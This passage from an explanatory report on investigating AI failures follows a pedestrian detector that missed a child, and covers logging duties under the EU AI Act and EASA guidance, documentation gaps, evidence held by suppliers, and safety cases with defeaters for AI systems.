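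The company can at least keep a digital fingerprint of the images, a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different string. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes a system that fingerprints the data, scripts, settings and parameters, combines the results into one value and stores it in a ledger that is hard to alter. An investigator could use that value to check whether anyone had swapped the training images after the crash. But nobody can turn a fingerprint back into images, so retraining the detector would still require the originals.

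The car also has to save its data even when it doesn't brake, or it would have no record of the missed child. SMIRK's radar triggers the detector whenever a collision is less than four seconds away, so the car should save the image and the score each time, whatever the detector reports.

With all six kinds of record, the manufacturer could tell the family which detector the car was running, what score it gave the child, which figures the training images showed and who had approved them. It could also retrain the detector with images of children and report whether the new version detected the child. The family would probably learn more from this than from a heat map.

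### Duties to record

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system's sale, and help deployers monitor its operation.

The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For other systems, traceability need only be "appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider of a ventilator model could argue that this requires logging each prediction but not the patient data used to make it.

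The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends more. It links Article 12 to logging each output with its details, tracking training runs, and giving every dataset and pipeline run an identifier. A company that followed this advice would have most of the records in the table, although the article doesn't expressly require records of training.

Even a full log of inputs and outputs may not show who made a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) proposes that logs should also record when authority passes between a person and the system, when a person checks an output, and who is responsible for the final decision. Such a log would be useful when a remote assistant's answer determines what a driverless car does next. But the paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a legal case about an airline's chatbot, so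 it isn't evidence that these logs would improve an accident investigation.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the duty begins on the same dates as those in Articles 13 and 14, and like them it won't apply directly to cars and aircraft. The laws on those products are expected to incorporate requirements like those in Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", according to a recital in the amending regulation, which the European Union published in July 2026.

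Logs may also be deleted too soon. According to the compliance notes in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, deployers must keep them for at least six months. That is long enough if a crash prompts an immediate investigation, but a hospital might need a year to notice that a model works badly for one group of patients.

Objective EXP-09 in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, its 2024 concept paper, comes much closer to what an investigator needs. The applicant should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with its user. EASA has three uses in mind:

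- Monitoring operations: an airline checks whether it is using the system safely, for example by studying how its pilots respond to it.
- Continuous safety assessment: the developer looks for unexpected behaviour, or for inputs that differ from those it planned for.
- Accident investigation: official investigators reconstruct the events that led to an accident or serious incident.

For the first two uses, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, and let the organisation follow trends. Investigators should also be able to tell when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's actions. An aircraft needs a memory unit that can survive a crash and keep its data without power. The applicant should also supply tools that convert the data into a form people can read.

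EASA also wants the system to check whether its inputs fall within the conditions it was designed for, and to record the results. SMIRK has a similar check for unfamiliar images, but it runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it would have recorded nothing about the child.

EASA limits the third use to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. A family suing the manufacturer would have to obtain the recordings some other way.

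### How complete is the documentation?

Developers can document a dataset in a data card, which describes where the data came from, how people labelled them and what is missing. A model card gives a model's intended use, test results and known limits. A good data card for SMIRK would state that the training images show three adults and that the wider collection has no girls.

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how developers carry out such practices. One of them, by Foalem and colleagues in 2025, examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged technical information such as training metrics and running speed, and rarely logged results for particular groups of people or anything about explanations. Since these projects had already adopted tools for responsible AI, other open-source projects may well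 log even less. A carmaker preparing for approval presumably keeps better records than a volunteer project, but the study can't show how much better.

Nirujan and colleagues describe how documentation that people write by hand after development also goes out of date as the system's code, data and settings change. An investigator might then read a description of an earlier detector that the car was no longer running. One tool addresses this by prompting developers to write the documentation as they write the code and linking the two.

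The research has a gap at labelling, the stage where SMIRK's box labels went wrong. The reviewers counted 34 studies that dealt with deployment and only one that dealt with labelling. Another team might have counted differently, because the reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include (their kappa was 0.28 when they read the full papers), but the difference is too large for this alone to explain.

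### Evidence held by different companies

The organisation that has to explain a failure often doesn't have the evidence to do so. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), point out that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service, but not the model version, instructions or thresholds behind a particular result. Their examples are hiring, credit and customer complaints, but a hospital that uses a language model on another company's server would have the same problem. After a harmful recommendation, it might have the patient record it sent and the advice it received, but not know which version of the model gave that advice.

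For a car, four companies might hold the evidence. The carmaker has the camera image, the detector's supplier has the training images, a labelling firm has the instructions it gave its annotators, and the chip maker has the compiler's source code. Even if each company answered every question about its own part, the investigator might still be unable to repeat the whole process.

Changes to Article 25 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), should help. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. An exception for free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models would probably cover YOLOv5.

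A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by adapting someone else's product. The original provider must then share documentation, describe known failure modes and allow targeted testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. This exemption is reasonable for a company that never intended its software for hospitals, but it also gives suppliers an easy way to withhold evidence.

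The laws on cars and aircraft are due to incorporate requirements from certain other articles but not Article 25, so a carmaker would have to negotiate its own access to the evidence. A sensible contract would require the supplier to keep each version of the detector, and the data used to develop it, for as long as cars with that version are on the road.

### A safety case for the detector

Records are most useful after something has gone wrong, but a safety case has to persuade people beforehand that a system is safe. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form with three parts: a claim that is either true or false, evidence that establishes relevant facts, and an argument that explains why those facts support the claim. Writers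 break a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence.

For SMIRK's detector in a real car, the top claim might be that the car's emergency braking for pedestrians is acceptably safe on rural single-lane roads, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. A small safety case could support it as follows:

| | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The images cover every type of pedestrian the car may meet | Counts of images by age, sex, clothing and movement | The collection may leave out a group that nobody thought to count |
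| Training | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, in every group | Test results for each group, from several training runs | A good average may hide many missed children |
| Tools | The network in the car detects the same people as the one the developers tested | Image-by-image comparison on the car's own chip | A later compiler update may change the results |
| Human role | Drivers usually brake when the system misses someone | Trials with drivers who have used the system for months | Drivers who trust the system may watch the road less closely |

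A complete case would also need sub-claims about the radar, the brakes and ghost braking. Even this small case would be useful, because counting the girls is enough to show that the first sub-claim is false. The manufacturer would have found a serious gap without explaining anything about the network.

The evidence for each sub-claim might be good and the argument that joins them still be wrong. Suppose the manufacturer combines the detector's misses with the driver's:

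$$P(\text{nobody brakes}) = P(\text{detector misses}) \times P(\text{driver fails} \mid \text{detector misses})$$

Driver trials have to include the situations in which the detector fails, because the pedestrians it misses may be the ones that people also find hard to see, such as a child half-hidden by a hedge. Suppose the detector misses 7% of pedestrians and drivers in ordinary traffic fail to brake for 5%. If drivers also fail to brake for 5% of the pedestrians that the detector misses, nobody brakes for 3.5 pedestrians in every 1,000. If they fail to brake for half of those pedestrians, the figure rises to 35 in every 1,000.

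Explanations fit best under the training sub-claim, where they can suggest further tests. The results of those tests, rather than the explanations, then serve as evidence. McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations could also help to justify the choice of model and data before release. After release, explanations of critical predictions could lead the manufacturer to revise its assumptions. They think explanations may come to matter more in assurance, because they doubt that checks on learned models will ever be as rigorous as those on conventional software. But they also warn that people will trust a system too much if an interpretation of it is presented as more rigorous or complete than it is. A safety case would make this mistake if it listed saliency maps as proof of safe behaviour.

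### Recent proposals

Borg and colleagues wrote a full safety case for SMIRK, but only for its use in a simulator. Three later projects have tried to adapt safety cases to other kinds of AI.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, starts from two standards of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They already require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists possible harms and the measures against them, but they don't define what evidence AI systems should provide about how they work. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five points:

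1. When identifying hazards, developers examine which factors the model relies on overall.
2. When checking the design, they compare explanations of individual predictions with what clinicians would expect.
3. During clinical evaluation, clinicians judge whether they can understand and use the explanations.
4. Before release, the safety case summarises these findings and the remaining risks.
5. After release, the developer monitors whether the explanations change over time.

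The plan is practical because hospitals and developers would not need any new documents. But Gigiu illustrates it only with a simulated sepsis-warning system, so nobody knows how well it would work in a hospital. The fifth step looks especially difficult, because random sampling or retraining can change the explanations even when the model is no less safe.

Lee and colleagues offer templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They also give patterns for common problems, such as judging a system when there is no certain right answer or when its model keeps changing. They apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, which shows how someone might use the templates but is weak evidence about systems that can injure people.

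*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that follow instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Their method therefore uses separate arguments that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. The second argument is needed because a car that refused every instruction would be useless.

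Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. They listed nine driving situations, such as overtaking and changing lanes, worked out what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each, and built part of a safety case from the results. The case covers SimLingo only in the simulator. They plan to study other driving models and want to add arguments about ambiguous or malicious instructions.

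None of the three projects measured whether safety cases reduce accidents. A feasible first test would be to give reviewers several safety cases with deliberate flaws and count how many flaws they find.

### Can people trust a safety case?

A company that writes a safety case wants to conclude that its system is safe, and people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe. Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. The bias contributed to the failure of a British safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that people working on the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

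One reply is to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. The last column of the detector's safety case contains four. The writers have to rule out each defeater or admit that they can't, which makes it harder to collect only favourable evidence. Yu and colleagues cite several attempts to generate defeaters with language models. This could turn up some that the developers missed, but a long list might also give false comfort, so someone with no stake in the car's release should look for defeaters too.

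A small update to an AI system can also make the evidence in its safety case out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that the system's owner may not control the updates if another company supplies the model. The usual response is to keep the safety case current with measurements from the system in use. Nirujan and colleagues describe proposals for railways and aviation in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

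Such monitoring has its own difficulties. If a sepsis warning leads doctors to treat a patient early, nobody can tell whether the patient would have developed sepsis without treatment. A medical imaging programme in the United States similarly lacks confirmed diagnoses to check predictions against, so it uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the imaging model's predictions. But the extracted diagnoses may also be wrong. Staff may also start to ignore monitors that raise too many unhelpful alarms, or switch them off.

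Rechecking only the sub-claim that an update affects saves effort but is risky, because changes can interact. In the invented example of the car for use at dusk, three changes did far more harm together than separately. A carmaker that can't test the complete new version for every update should release fewer updates.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because a manufacturer may not want competitors to see its data, test results or known weaknesses, and a safety case is difficult to judge without them. The manufacturer can show the full case to a regulator or an independent assessor in confidence. Lee and colleagues propose a system in which government bodies or accredited assessors check safety cases and a registry stores the approved versions, so that oversight bodies can compare them and follow changes.

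This would let experts examine the evidence, but the child's family would still have to trust a conclusion they couldn't check. The manufacturer could publish its claims, its miss rates for each group and the doubts it had not ruled out, without releasing the parameters or the training images. Publishing a miss rate for children might embarrass the company, but it would hardly help a competitor build a detector.
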